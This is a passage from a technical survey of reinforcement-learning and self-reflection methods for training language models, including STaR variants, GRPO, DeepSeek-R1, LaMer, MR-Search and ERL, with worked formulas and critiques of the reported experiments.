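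V-STaR beat earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. Some of its lead over STaR-style training comes from extra attempts, since V-STaR chose among 64 candidates while the STaR-style models had one try. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, is a fairer comparison because it also samples many solutions. V-STaR beat it on GSM8K, though its lead shrank slightly beyond 64 candidates.

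The generator learned nothing from the failures. Hosseini and colleagues tested whether the verifier, which is also a language model, could write the solutions itself. After a few updates it got worse at solving problems, even as it got better at ranking solutions. They also tried using the verifier to choose which correct solutions the generator would train on, with no substantial gain. V-STaR therefore needs a second model and many attempts for every new question. It also inherits a weakness of the answer check, which counts a lucky guess as the correct solution in a training pair.

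### Rewards from ordinary text

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, removed the need for questions with known answers. Their model reads web pages and writes a short hidden thought after every token. It then predicts the text that actually comes next. A thought earns a reward if it makes that text more likely than the other thoughts sampled at the same point did:

reward = log p(following text | this thought) − log p̄(following text)

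where p̄ is the average over those thoughts. If the average probability is 10% and one thought raises it to 20%, that thought's reward is log 2, or about 0.69. A thought that lowers the probability to 5% would get −0.69. In practice, Zelikman and colleagues left out the negative rewards because training was more stable without them, while acknowledging that this might introduce some bias. Quiet-STaR therefore strengthens useful thoughts but, like STaR, never directly pushes down the bad ones.

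Thoughts are initially unhelpful because the model hasn't learned to use them. A small added network sets how much each prediction depends on the thought, so the model can ignore the thought when it doesn't help.

The researchers trained Mistral 7B this way on a collection of mathematical web pages. Without training on either task, the model improved from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Longer thoughts led to larger gains. Training on more general web text raised accuracy less, to 8.1% and 42.6%.

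The thoughts barely improved prediction when averaged over all tokens. They helped mostly with hard tokens, such as the name of the next theorem to use in a proof. This makes sense, since completing "run-" with "ing" takes no thought. But the reward measures how well a thought predicts the text, whether or not the text is true, so a thought that helps predict a common mistake would also be rewarded.

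The method also takes a lot of compute, because the model writes many hidden tokens for each visible one. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) reduces the compute by training the model in stages of increasing difficulty. A final stage of reinforcement learning returns the model to ordinary next-token prediction without hidden thoughts.

### GRPO: scoring each attempt against its group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It simplifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older policy-gradient method. PPO subtracts a baseline from each reward, and it trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict that baseline at every token. This takes a lot of memory, and the predictions are hard to learn when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO instead samples a group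 of attempts at the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline:

advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The five attempts in the earlier example had rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each success has an advantage of +1.22 and each failure has −0.82. STaR would discard the three failures, but GRPO makes their text less likely.

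Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. In a group of 16 with one success, the success has an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. With 15 successes and one failure, each success has an advantage of about +0.26 and the failure about −3.9.

GRPO can take several training steps on one batch of attempts, and with each step the model drifts further from the version that wrote them. To correct for this, the formula multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the text's new probability to its old one. Once this ratio has moved too far from 1, the formula stops rewarding further change in the same direction. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy.

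Every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, so a correct line in a failed solution becomes less likely, along with the error that caused the failure. Averaging over many groups partly corrects this. Suppose half of all solutions contain a certain line, and that 60% of these succeed, compared with 20% of the rest. The average reward is 0.4. Before the division by the standard deviation, the line's average advantage is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = +0.2, so training makes it more likely overall. But it takes many attempts to estimate this average reliably, especially if the line has only a small effect on success.

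If all the attempts in a GRPO group fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. When a model solves a question 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has an 85% chance of containing no successes. With 64 attempts, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, the chance falls to 53%. STaR without hints has the same problem with questions the model can't solve.

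The advantages are also zero if every attempt succeeds, so GRPO stops training the model on questions that it has mastered. Koh and colleagues found that STaR, by contrast, keeps training on them.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used GRPO on a much larger scale to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a pretrained base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Simple rules gave one reward for a correct answer or for code that passed its tests, and another for marking off the reasoning from the answer, but nothing scored the content of the reasoning.

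The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses became much longer. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. This is within-trial reasoning, but the model learned it from an outer loop that rewarded attempts ending in the right answer. Huang and colleagues tested reviews that came from prompting, without such training.

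The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was readable, and R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one solution. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI began with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language, though this reward slightly lowered performance. After an initial stage of reinforcement learning, it also brought back the filter, sampling new responses, keeping the acceptable ones and fine-tuning on them together with data for tasks such as writing. A second stage of reinforcement learning followed.

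### Testing whether failures help

*DeepSeekMath* compared GRPO with two filtering methods, using a model with 1.3 billion weights. One method trained on correct solutions that the model had written before training began. The other kept sampling new solutions as the model changed. It did significantly better, mostly late in training, when the old solutions no longer resembled what the model would write. GRPO did better than both, which the paper attributes to penalizing bad solutions and varying the size of each update.

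Some of GRPO's gain in this comparison may have come from its finer scores rather than from learning from failures. Its rewards came from a trained reward model that gave graded scores, while the filtering methods only distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

A second result suggests a limit to what the larger, 7-billion-weight version learned from GRPO. When the model answered each question many times, training made the majority answer right more often but did not raise the chance that at least one answer was right. *DeepSeekMath* concludes that training mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. By contrast, Singh and colleagues found that filtering raised PaLM 2-L's chance of at least one correct solution at every number of samples they tried. The difference may arise because GRPO reused questions from the model's earlier fine-tuning,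 which *DeepSeekMath* suggests as a possible explanation, along with its simple sampling method.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) tested the value of failures more directly in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* and explained why so many methods leave them out. Suppose a model trains repeatedly on a fixed set of old attempts, with a reward of +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. Training can raise the probability of a success only as far as 1, but it can keep lowering the log-probability of a failure without limit, which eventually damages the model's other outputs. Sampling new attempts avoids this problem because failures that have become very unlikely rarely appear in the new training data.

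Their method, TOPR, keeps the full weight on successes but reduces the weight on a failure as its probability falls:

weight on a failure = min(1, new probability / old probability)

Once a failed solution is a tenth as likely as it was, it has a tenth of its original influence.

Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem. Without the reduced weights, the model improved at first, but by the end most of its output was unusable. PPO made little progress because most of the solutions soon fell outside the range in which it allows updates. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than TOPR with both correct and incorrect ones. Much of the benefit came on questions for which the model had found few or no correct solutions.

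They then varied how much the successes and failures counted. With a baseline of *c*, a success has a weight of 1 − c and a failure has a weight of 1 + c. If *p* is the actual share of successes in the data, their effective share is

p(1 − c) / [ p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c) ]

A baseline of −1 gives failures no weight, which reproduces STaR's filter. If half of the solutions are correct, a baseline of 0.6 gives each success a weight of 0.4 and each failure a weight of 1.6, so successes have an effective share of 20%.

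Accuracy was highest on both GSM8K and MATH when the effective share of successes was about 10–20%. On GSM8K, this held whether the actual share was 10% or 50%. Accuracy dropped markedly when the effective share was above 50%, and it also fell when the share was very low. With too few successes, training lowers the probability of almost everything in the data, including the correct solutions. A large number of failures is therefore useful, but training still needs some successes.

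GRPO's baseline always gives successes and failures equal total weight, for an effective share of 50%. In the group of five, two successes at +1.22 balance three failures at −0.82. The Le Roux and colleagues result doesn't mean that this baseline is wrong, because it comes from training on a fixed batch of solutions, whereas GRPO regularly samples new ones. If the attempts come from the current model, changing the baseline doesn't change the average update, although it can make the updates more or less noisy.

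The choice of examples mattered too. Le Roux and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one, and filled the rest of the training batch with randomly chosen failures. GSM8K accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they chose solutions uniformly at random. This selection method worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

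They also used TOPR to train a verifier, whose accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%. Much of the gain came from learning the required format, since the share of unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. Weighting votes among 32 solutions by the verifier's judgments gave 61.5% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for ordinary voting.

### What rewarding only the answer does to the steps

Failures tell a model more about which attempts lead to wrong answers, but the reward still ignores the reasoning. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, analyzed when a filter on answers will nevertheless improve the steps. They made three main simplifications:

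- Each step depends only on the one before it, which is known as the Markov property. For example, a model can get from 3 + 3 + 4 to 6 + 4 without knowing that the original problem was 1 + 2 + 3 + 4.
- Fine-tuning fits the data exactly. If 70% of the kept solutions take a certain step from a given point, the new model takes it 70% of the time.
- The model never sees the answer as a hint, so there is no rationalization.

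Under these assumptions, they proved that if the model starts out better than random guessing at every step, its accuracy at each step improves toward perfect. The result still holds if one step starts at chance, but if two or more do, the theory predicts no improvement.

The smallest case has two steps with two possible results each. Imagine a calculation in which the only possible mistake is to flip the sign. Two sign errors cancel out, so an attempt reaches the right answer if both steps are correct or both are wrong. If the first step is correct with probability *a* and the second with probability *b*, then

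P(right answer) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The filter keeps only these attempts. The share of them with correct steps becomes the new probability of a correct step, for both steps:

new probability = ab / [ ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) ]

This is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that a step is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong:

new odds = a/(1 − a) × b/(1 − b)

If both steps start at a probability of 0.60, each has odds of 1.5. After one round, each has odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 0.69. If both start at 0.50, the odds stay at 1 × 1 = 1 in every round.

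The theorem doesn't cover steps that start below chance, but the same algebra applies to them. The table is a calculation from the paper's assumptions, not an experimental result.

| Round | Correct step, starting at 0.60 | Correct step, starting at 0.40 | Right answer, from either start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
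| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

Both models improve in accuracy and have identical scores in every round, but one learns to reason correctly while the other learns to make two errors that cancel out. Researchers could tell them apart only by inspecting their reasoning steps.

Penalizing failures wouldn't fix this. If the second step is correct only 40% of the time, a correct first step leads to the right answer in 40% of attempts, while a wrong first step does so in 60%. A policy gradient would therefore also favor the wrong step. The credit assignment is accurate in this case, and the problem is that the reward measures only the answer.

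Errors cancel much less often when there are more ways to be wrong. If each step has 64 possible results and the wrong ones are equally likely, two steps that are each correct 40% of the time would both be correct in about 97% of the kept solutions. The risk of keeping solutions with faulty reasoning is therefore greatest when there are few options, which fits STaR's difficulty with yes-or-no questions.

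Chang and colleagues checked the theory with GPT-2 and two newer small models on tasks such as converting a number to binary in three steps. At each step, they gave the model only the previous step and a fixed set of valid results to choose from. The share of kept solutions that contained errors fell from round to round, as predicted. The models improved faster than predicted because fine-tuning exaggerated the frequencies of the most common steps instead of matching them exactly.

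Real language models can read the whole prompt, which weakens the theory's reassuring conclusion. Chang and colleagues show this in the two-step case by letting the second step also see the question. Every kept solution ends in the right answer, including those with a wrong first step. The model therefore learns to get the answer from the question, whatever the first step was. If both steps start at 0.60, accuracy reaches 100% after one round of training, but 31% of the solutions still contain a wrong step. Further rounds can't remove these solutions, because the filter now accepts every solution.

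A possible remedy is to score each step. *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO worked better with step scores than with one score for the whole solution. But step scores can be wrong too. The paper notes that about 20% of the labels are incorrect in PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators carefully judged individual steps.

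## Training a model to improve over several trials

Reflexion never changes the weights of the model that writes its reflections, so the model gets no better at writing them. But a training method can score each reflection by the result of the next trial and use that score to improve the model. *R³L* (2026), which trains models to reflect and retry, reports that when training began, retries scored hardly any better than first attempts in most of its set-ups, which left plenty of room for improvement.

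### Scoring a reflection by the next trial

Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, trained a separate model to write the reflections. The actor was GPT-3 or GPT-4, whose weights they couldn't change. The reflector was a model with 7 billion weights, of which they trained only a small added set. Each reflection got the score

score = return of the next trial − return of the trial it describes

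where the return is the total reward of a trial. HotpotQA answers could earn partial credit, so a reflection that took the agent from 0.4 to 1.0 scored 0.6. One that changed nothing scored 0. The actor's output had almost no randomness, so a change in its result was probably due to the reflection and not to luck.

With GPT-3 as the actor and four retries, the trained reflector raised success on ALFWorld to 100%, compared with 84% for Reflexion. The lead on ALFWorld was largest after one retry, at 98% to 77%. The lead was much smaller on HotpotQA (54% to 50%) and WebShop (36% to 35%). Plain retries would have been a weak control, since an actor with so little randomness mostly repeats itself. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning isn't informative either, because that baseline trained only 2.25 million weights and reached 60% on ALFWorld, below GPT-3's score without any retries.

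Yao and colleagues credit the trained reflector with better analysis of what went wrong, but their main example doesn't quite support this. The agent was asked for a spin-off of the cartoon *Teen Titans* and answered with both the original series and the spin-off. An untrained reflector told the agent to repeat the searches it had already done. The trained one drew attention to the word "spinoff", but it also wrote that the agent had failed to find the series, although the series was half of the agent's answer. Because the reward is based on the next trial's result, a hint that happens to help can be rewarded as much as a correct diagnosis.

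In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) had the same model attempt a task, write a reflection if it failed, and try again. If the second try succeeds, GRPO rewards only the tokens of the reflection, so training never directly reinforces the answer itself. They tested this on function calling, where the model chooses a software tool and fills in its inputs, and on Countdown, where it combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

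| Task and model | Untrained, first try | Untrained, with second try | Trained, first try | Trained, with second try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, Qwen2-1.5B | 32.6 | 34.8 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Function calling, Qwen2-7B | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Function calling, Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 74.9 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 |

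Most of these models got better at correcting their failures on a second try. Qwen2-7B corrected 9% of its failures before training and 18% after, while Llama-3.1-8B only improved from 17% to 20%. But the biggest gains were on the first try, before the model had written any reflection. The models' scores on other reasoning tests did not rise. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved almost six times as many Countdown problems on its first try after training, but its GSM8K score fell from 59.4% to 58.0%. These results are evidence against Bensal and colleagues' suggestion that practice at reflecting improved the models' reasoning in general.

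Another possibility is that a reflection on a failed Countdown problem often contains more work on that problem, so rewarding the reflection teaches the model to solve Countdown. Bensal and colleagues give one example of a trained reflection, and it is short and general, which is some evidence against this. They did not compare the method with plain second tries or ordinary GRPO, and they left transfer between tasks to future work.

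### Passing credit back to earlier trials

Both of these methods reward only the reflection, and only for the trial that follows it. LaMer, the method that Jiang and colleagues introduced in December 2025, also rewards the actions inside a trial for what happens in later ones. LaMer trains on a series of up to three trials at the same task, which ends early if one succeeds. An action in trial *n* gets the credit

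credit = reward from the rest of trial n + γ × (return of trial n+1) + γ² × (return of trial n+2) + …

The cross-trial discount γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the rewards from later trials count toward the credit for earlier ones. Suppose three trials earn rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The first trial gets a credit of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the second gets 0.9 and the third gets 1. Ordinary training would give the first two no credit because it treats each trial separately.

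This makes it worthwhile to use an early trial to gather information. Imagine a puzzle whose hidden layout stays the same from trial to trial. An agent that plays for an immediate win succeeds 40% of the time but learns nothing from a failure, so its chance is 40% in every trial. An agent that explores succeeds in only 20% of first trials, but a failure teaches it enough to succeed 90% of the time from then on. The expected credit for the first trial is

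playing to win: 0.4 + γ(0.6 × 0.4) + γ²(0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4)

exploring: 0.2 + γ(0.8 × 0.9) + γ²(0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9)

With γ = 0, as in ordinary training, playing to win is better than exploring, 0.40 to 0.20. With γ = 0.9, exploring is better, 0.91 to 0.73. The two are equal when γ is about 0.45.

The credit is still coarse, because every action in the first trial gets the same bonus for a success in the third, even if the action revealed nothing or the success was luck. As with GRPO, training has to average over many series of trials to isolate the early actions that helped.

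### What LaMer gained

Jiang and colleagues used LaMer to train Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, WebShop and MineSweeper, a puzzle in which the player must uncover every safe square without hitting a hidden mine. After each failed trial, the model wrote a reflection, which LaMer rewarded according to the next trial's result. For each task, LaMer sampled eight series of three trials and the ordinary reinforcement-learning baselines sampled 24 independent trials, so both used the same number per update. But LaMer took about twice as long to train because the trials in a series have to run one after another.

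The strongest baseline was GiGPO, a relative of GRPO. The figures are percentages of tasks solved within one trial or within three.

| Method | Sokoban, 1 | Sokoban, 3 | MineSweeper, 1 | MineSweeper, 3 | WebShop, 1 | WebShop, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, untrained | 6.4 | 12.1 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| GiGPO, independent retries | 41.6 | 44.1 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| GiGPO, given memory at test time | – | 47.9 | – | 60.4 | – | 74.0 |
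| LaMer | 42.4 | 55.9 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

Within three trials, LaMer beat independent retries of the baseline by 12 to 19 points. Giving the baseline its earlier trials and reflections closed only a small part of the gap and slightly lowered its score on WebShop. The benefit therefore depended on training the model to use those trials and reflections. On MineSweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first trial, as expected of a model that explores first.

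Some of LaMer's lead probably comes from its more varied play across trials. If GiGPO had an independent 52% chance on every MineSweeper board, three trials would solve 89% of them, but they solved only 55%. Some boards are harder than others, but ordinary training had also made the model's play more uniform, so a retry often repeated the first trial. Jiang and colleagues didn't include a version of LaMer that carries nothing over between trials, which would have shown how much variety alone contributes.

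LaMer solved 34.8% of Sokoban tasks when it carried over only the trajectories from earlier attempts, and 56.4% when it carried over only the reflections. On MineSweeper the figures were 69.5% and 80.5%, and on WebShop 89.3% and 92.8%. Reflections alone also did better than reflections and trajectories together on all three, perhaps because the shorter prompt was more focused.

The reflections don't have to be sound to be useful. One from a trained MineSweeper agent recommends a square because it touches no uncovered squares, then notes that it touches a square showing a 2. This is a contradiction, because only uncovered squares show numbers.

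The best discount was 0.6 on Sokoban and WebShop and 0.9 on MineSweeper, where early information about the hidden mines is especially useful. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, LaMer again beat GiGPO on Sokoban, by 20.3% to 6.3% within three trials. But LaMer had already reached 17.6% after the first, so very little of that lead came from learning between trials.

LaMer kept its advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning when Jiang and colleagues added boxes to Sokoban or mines to MineSweeper, although both methods got worse. They also trained on four of ALFWorld's six types of chore and tested on the other two, which use the same environment and commands. LaMer reached 81.0% on chores that involve cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and 50.2% compared with 36.0% on chores that require finding and placing two objects.

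### Revising an answer without being told it is wrong

LaMer's agent finds out after each trial whether it succeeded. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, March 2026) introduced MR-Search, whose agent gets no such feedback when in use. The agent searches Wikipedia to answer a question, reflects, and tries again, for three trials in all. Only the last answer counts, so the agent can lose a right answer by revising it. Huang and colleagues objected to methods that stop revising once the answer matches the answer key. MR-Search meets this objection because it uses the key only during training.

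Training subtracts from each trial's score the average score of the same-numbered trial in the other series of its group. It then credits each trial with the sum of these differences from that trial onward. Suppose one series goes wrong, wrong, right, and that of the other four series in the group, one gets the first trial right, one the second and two the third. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the differences are −0.25, −0.25 and +0.5. With no discount, the sums are 0 for the first trial, +0.25 for the second and +0.5 for the third. If each trial were credited only with its own difference, training would make the first two less likely, even though they may have led to the right answer.

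Using a model with 7 billion weights, MR-Search averaged 46.0% over seven sets of questions, compared with 42.1% for Search-R1, a search agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. With 3 billion weights, the averages were 41.4% and 34.7%. But MR-Search had three trials, while Search-R1 had only one. Xiao and colleagues therefore also tested two versions of Search-R1, one with extra rounds of reflection and one that took the most common of several independent answers. MR-Search beat both. Xiao and colleagues don't report giving the two methods the same amount of training computation.

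Cross-trial credit accounts for much of the gain. With the discount set to 0, MR-Search averaged 43.8%, close to Search-R1's 43.5% in the same comparison. Removing the rewards for early trials, to encourage exploration, raised accuracy from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher, a set of questions that need longer searches, but lowered it on all seven other sets.

The main experiment took its training questions from two of the seven question sets. On the other five, MR-Search scored 2 to 5 points higher than Search-R1. The advantage therefore carried over to new questions, but the search tool and the copy of Wikipedia were the same as in training.

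### Rewarding progress and self-assessment

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, reward something other than the next trial's result. After each trial, the agent estimates how much of the task it completed, judges whether it succeeded, and writes a lesson. The estimate of progress, from 0 to 1, can earn the trial a bonus:

bonus = max(0, estimated progress − best past success rate on this task)

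If the agent's best success rate on a task so far is 25%, a failed trial with an estimated progress of 0.6 receives a reward of 0.35. Once the best success rate reaches 75%, the same trial receives no reward. An agent that finds the right product but fails to buy it is therefore rewarded only early in training.

The lessons go into a memory for later tasks. The agent retrieves them by how similar their original task is to the current one and how useful they have been, with a preference for lessons it has rarely tried. Because a lesson's ranking depends on what happened after the agent used it, this method partly tests its lessons, which ExpeL's votes do not.

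In one version of RetroAgent, training also rewards the agent for correctly judging whether it succeeded. This judgment is easier to check than the quality of a lesson, but a model can correctly judge that it failed and still write a useless lesson. The formula also multiplies this reward by the trial's reward, so if failed trials score 0, the agent gets no reward for recognizing a failure. The progress estimate is also a weak point, because the model that produces it benefits from it.

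Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, RetroAgent nevertheless beat GRPO by 27.1 points on Sokoban, 18.3 on ALFWorld, 15.4 on WebShop and 8.9 on MineSweeper. Zhang and colleagues also report that it outperformed earlier methods that train across trials and did well on tasks outside the training distribution. But RetroAgent differs from GRPO in its bonus, its memory and the extra text it generates after every trial, so its leads over GRPO don't measure the value of reflection by itself.

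### Environments the model has never seen

A model that has learned how to learn should also improve over several trials in an unfamiliar environment. Lin, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (February 2026). They trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested them on two games that weren't in the training data. These were a maze in which the agent could see only the squares next to its own, and Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess.

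ORBIT is simpler than LaMer. The agent plays three trials with the full record of earlier ones in its prompt, and GRPO rewards the whole series by the number of trials the agent won. The agent gets no instruction to reflect, but sometimes does. In one maze, it summarized its two failed routes at the start of the third trial and then took a different one.

The untrained model with 8 billion weights won 22% of third trials in the maze. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games raised this to 45%, and ORBIT raised it to 55%. On Mastermind, the untrained model won 27% of third trials, the model with ordinary training won 21%, and the model trained with ORBIT won 59%. A series contains up to three times as much play as a single trial, so the model trained with ORBIT also had more practice, unless the baseline trained on three times as many samples.

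The maze or hidden sequence stays the same over the three trials, so an agent that wins once, even by luck, can copy its solution in the next trial. A rising success rate therefore doesn't reflect only learning from failure. Lin and colleagues also looked at what happened after failures. In the second trial, ORBIT visited 4.7 new positions on average, compared with 1.6 for the untrained model and 4.1 for the one with ordinary training. Ordinary training produced nearly as much exploration, so ORBIT's advantage must lie partly in how it used what it found.

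Larger models gained more, mainly in the third trial. The version with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2 on these two games. However, to compare model sizes, Lin and colleagues used the checkpoint of each model that succeeded most in the third trial.

*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, May 2026) sets a different test, in which the agent never retries a task. A reflector reads the trajectories from three or five tasks of one type, such as cooling an object and putting it somewhere, and rewrites the agent's instructions. The agent then tries each task in a new batch once. Training changes only the reflector's weights, and the reflector's reward is the agent's success when the agent replays the old batch with the new instructions.

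The trained reflector beat an untrained copy of the same model in 11 of 12 comparisons on types of task that were absent from training. The tasks came from ALFWorld and MiniHack, a set of small grid worlds. The gains were clearest when the reflector read five trajectories. For example, success on ALFWorld's two-object chores was 41.2% with the trained reflector and 28.3% with the untrained one. With three trajectories, some of the gains were within the variation between runs. The single-try design rules out lucky retries, but the reported score is the best from ten sets of instructions, selected on the same tasks used for scoring. This inflates the improvement over the agent's original instructions, though it affects both reflectors alike. Shalev and colleagues didn't compare their method with ordinary reinforcement learning of the agent itself.

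They also used the reflectors trained on MiniHack in ALFWorld, which looks completely different. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, and the last row is the unweighted average of the six above it.

| ALFWorld chore | Untrained, 3 trajectories | Trained, 3 trajectories | Untrained, 5 trajectories | Trained, 5 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 89.1 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 83.4 |
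| Examine in light | 66.2 | 64.6 | 61.5 | 73.1 |
| Clean and place | 56.7 | 39.6 | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| Heat and place | 25.0 | 19.4 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Cool and place | 42.4 | 27.6 | 38.8 | 34.0 |
| Two objects | 34.6 | 25.4 | 28.3 | 35.0 |
| Average | 52.3 | 43.9 | 48.2 | 54.0 |

With five trajectories, the trained reflector beat the untrained one by an average of 5.8 points and did better on four of the six chores, which Shalev and colleagues describe as significant evidence of transfer between benchmarks. But the untrained reflector worked better with three trajectories than with five, and the trained reflector's average lead over that version is only 1.7 points. The reflector trained on three trajectories did worse than the untrained one on every chore. Shalev and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, since a batch of three hard tasks often contains no success to learn from. Learned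 reflection can therefore transfer to a very different environment, but it doesn't yet do so reliably.

### Short series and repeatable tasks

The experiments are small. Lin and colleagues trained on only five games and stopped at three trials because their models could read only about 32,000 tokens. A maze trial lasted at most nine moves and a Mastermind trial three guesses. Three software-engineering trials, at the average of 131,000 tokens mentioned earlier, would need nearly 400,000 tokens. Carrying less text from one trial to the next is a partial solution. LaMer did better when it carried over only reflections, but MR-Search usually lost a few points when it kept only the most recent trial.

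A harder limit is that most of these methods need tasks that can restart from the same point. Shalev and colleagues point out that a chess opponent won't repeat the same moves on request, and that a failed recipe uses up the ingredients. Their agent doesn't need to repeat tasks in use, but training its reflector and choosing the best instructions both require repetition. A simulator can provide those repetitions, but it can't make a real purchase or a sent email reversible once the agent is in use.

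Exploration can also do more harm outside a simulator. On MineSweeper, LaMer's success rate on the first trial was 8 points lower than the ordinary agent's, which is acceptable if two more trials follow and failure does no harm. For an agent that buys train tickets, a first trial spent gathering information could mean paying for the wrong ticket. Cross-trial training would then need a reward that accounts for the harm done by a failed trial, whereas LaMer and ORBIT score every failure as zero.

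## Learning from written feedback instead of a single score

The methods for training across several trials still update the weights from scores alone, but many environments return more than a score. When a program fails, the environment may return an error message showing that line 73 divided by zero, along with the input that caused it. This narrows down the fault far more than a score of 0. Reflexion used such messages without updating the weights, while STaR updated them but only checked answers against a key. From 2024 on, several methods used written feedback to update the weights, either by producing better training data or by scoring individual tokens.

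### Repairing failures before fine-tuning

*Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) keeps STaR's filter and adds a repair step. The agent makes three attempts at each training task, and the successful ones go into the training data. A second model, the reflector, gets each failed attempt along with feedback from the environment, such as test results, and writes a corrected version. If that version succeeds, it also goes into the training data. The agent then learns to produce the corrected attempt from the task alone. STaR's rationalization works similarly, except that the model is given the right answer, which the reflector doesn't see.

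The repairs helped most where the agent rarely succeeded by itself. On ALFWorld, the agent solved 11.2% of the training tasks unaided and 48.0% with the reflector's help. Training with repairs raised its success rate on new tasks from 8.9% to 51.4%, compared with 37.3% for filtering alone. On MBPP, where the agent already solved 66.9% of the training tasks, repairs raised the final score only from 54.5% to 56.4%. On HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B, they raised it by 2 points, or ten of the 500 test questions.

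When Dou and colleagues sampled up to six attempts per task from the agent alone, about as many as the agent and reflector make together, the agent solved fewer training tasks and did worse after training than with the reflector. However, Re-ReST needed extra computation to train the reflector, which learned from pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same task.

After training, the agent works without the reflector because reliable feedback is often unavailable when the agent is in use. Dou and colleagues also tried keeping the reflector and taking a vote. Three answers and three revisions, made without knowing which answers were wrong, scored 32.0% on HotpotQA, compared with 30.8% for six independent answers. Using the true answers to guide the revisions raised the score to 36.8%, so most of the possible benefit still depended on having those answers.

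### Experiential Reinforcement Learning

In February 2026, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (ERL), made reflection and retrying part of reinforcement learning. One round goes as follows:

1. The model attempts a task and gets written feedback and a reward.
2. If the reward is below a threshold, the model writes a reflection on how to improve. Its prompt contains the attempt, the feedback, the reward and a memory of reflections that worked earlier in training.
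3. The model tries again with the task and the new reflection in its prompt.
4. GRPO updates the weights using the first attempt, the reflection and the second attempt. The reflection gets the second attempt's reward.
5. If the second attempt earned a reward, the model also trains on it with the reflection removed from the prompt.

The last step minimizes

loss = −log p(second attempt | task), for successful second attempts only

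STaR does the same with hinted rationales, except that its hint is the correct answer instead of a reflection. But a second attempt at a puzzle has to solve it, whereas a hinted rationale only has to end in the answer the model was given.

Shi and colleagues tested ERL on HotpotQA, Sokoban and FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. They didn't tell the model the rules of Sokoban or FrozenLake, so it had to infer them from what happened when it played. The figures are average rewards, out of a maximum of 1.

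| Task and model | GRPO | ERL | ERL without memory | ERL without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Sokoban, Olmo-3-7B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| FrozenLake, Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, Olmo-3-7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

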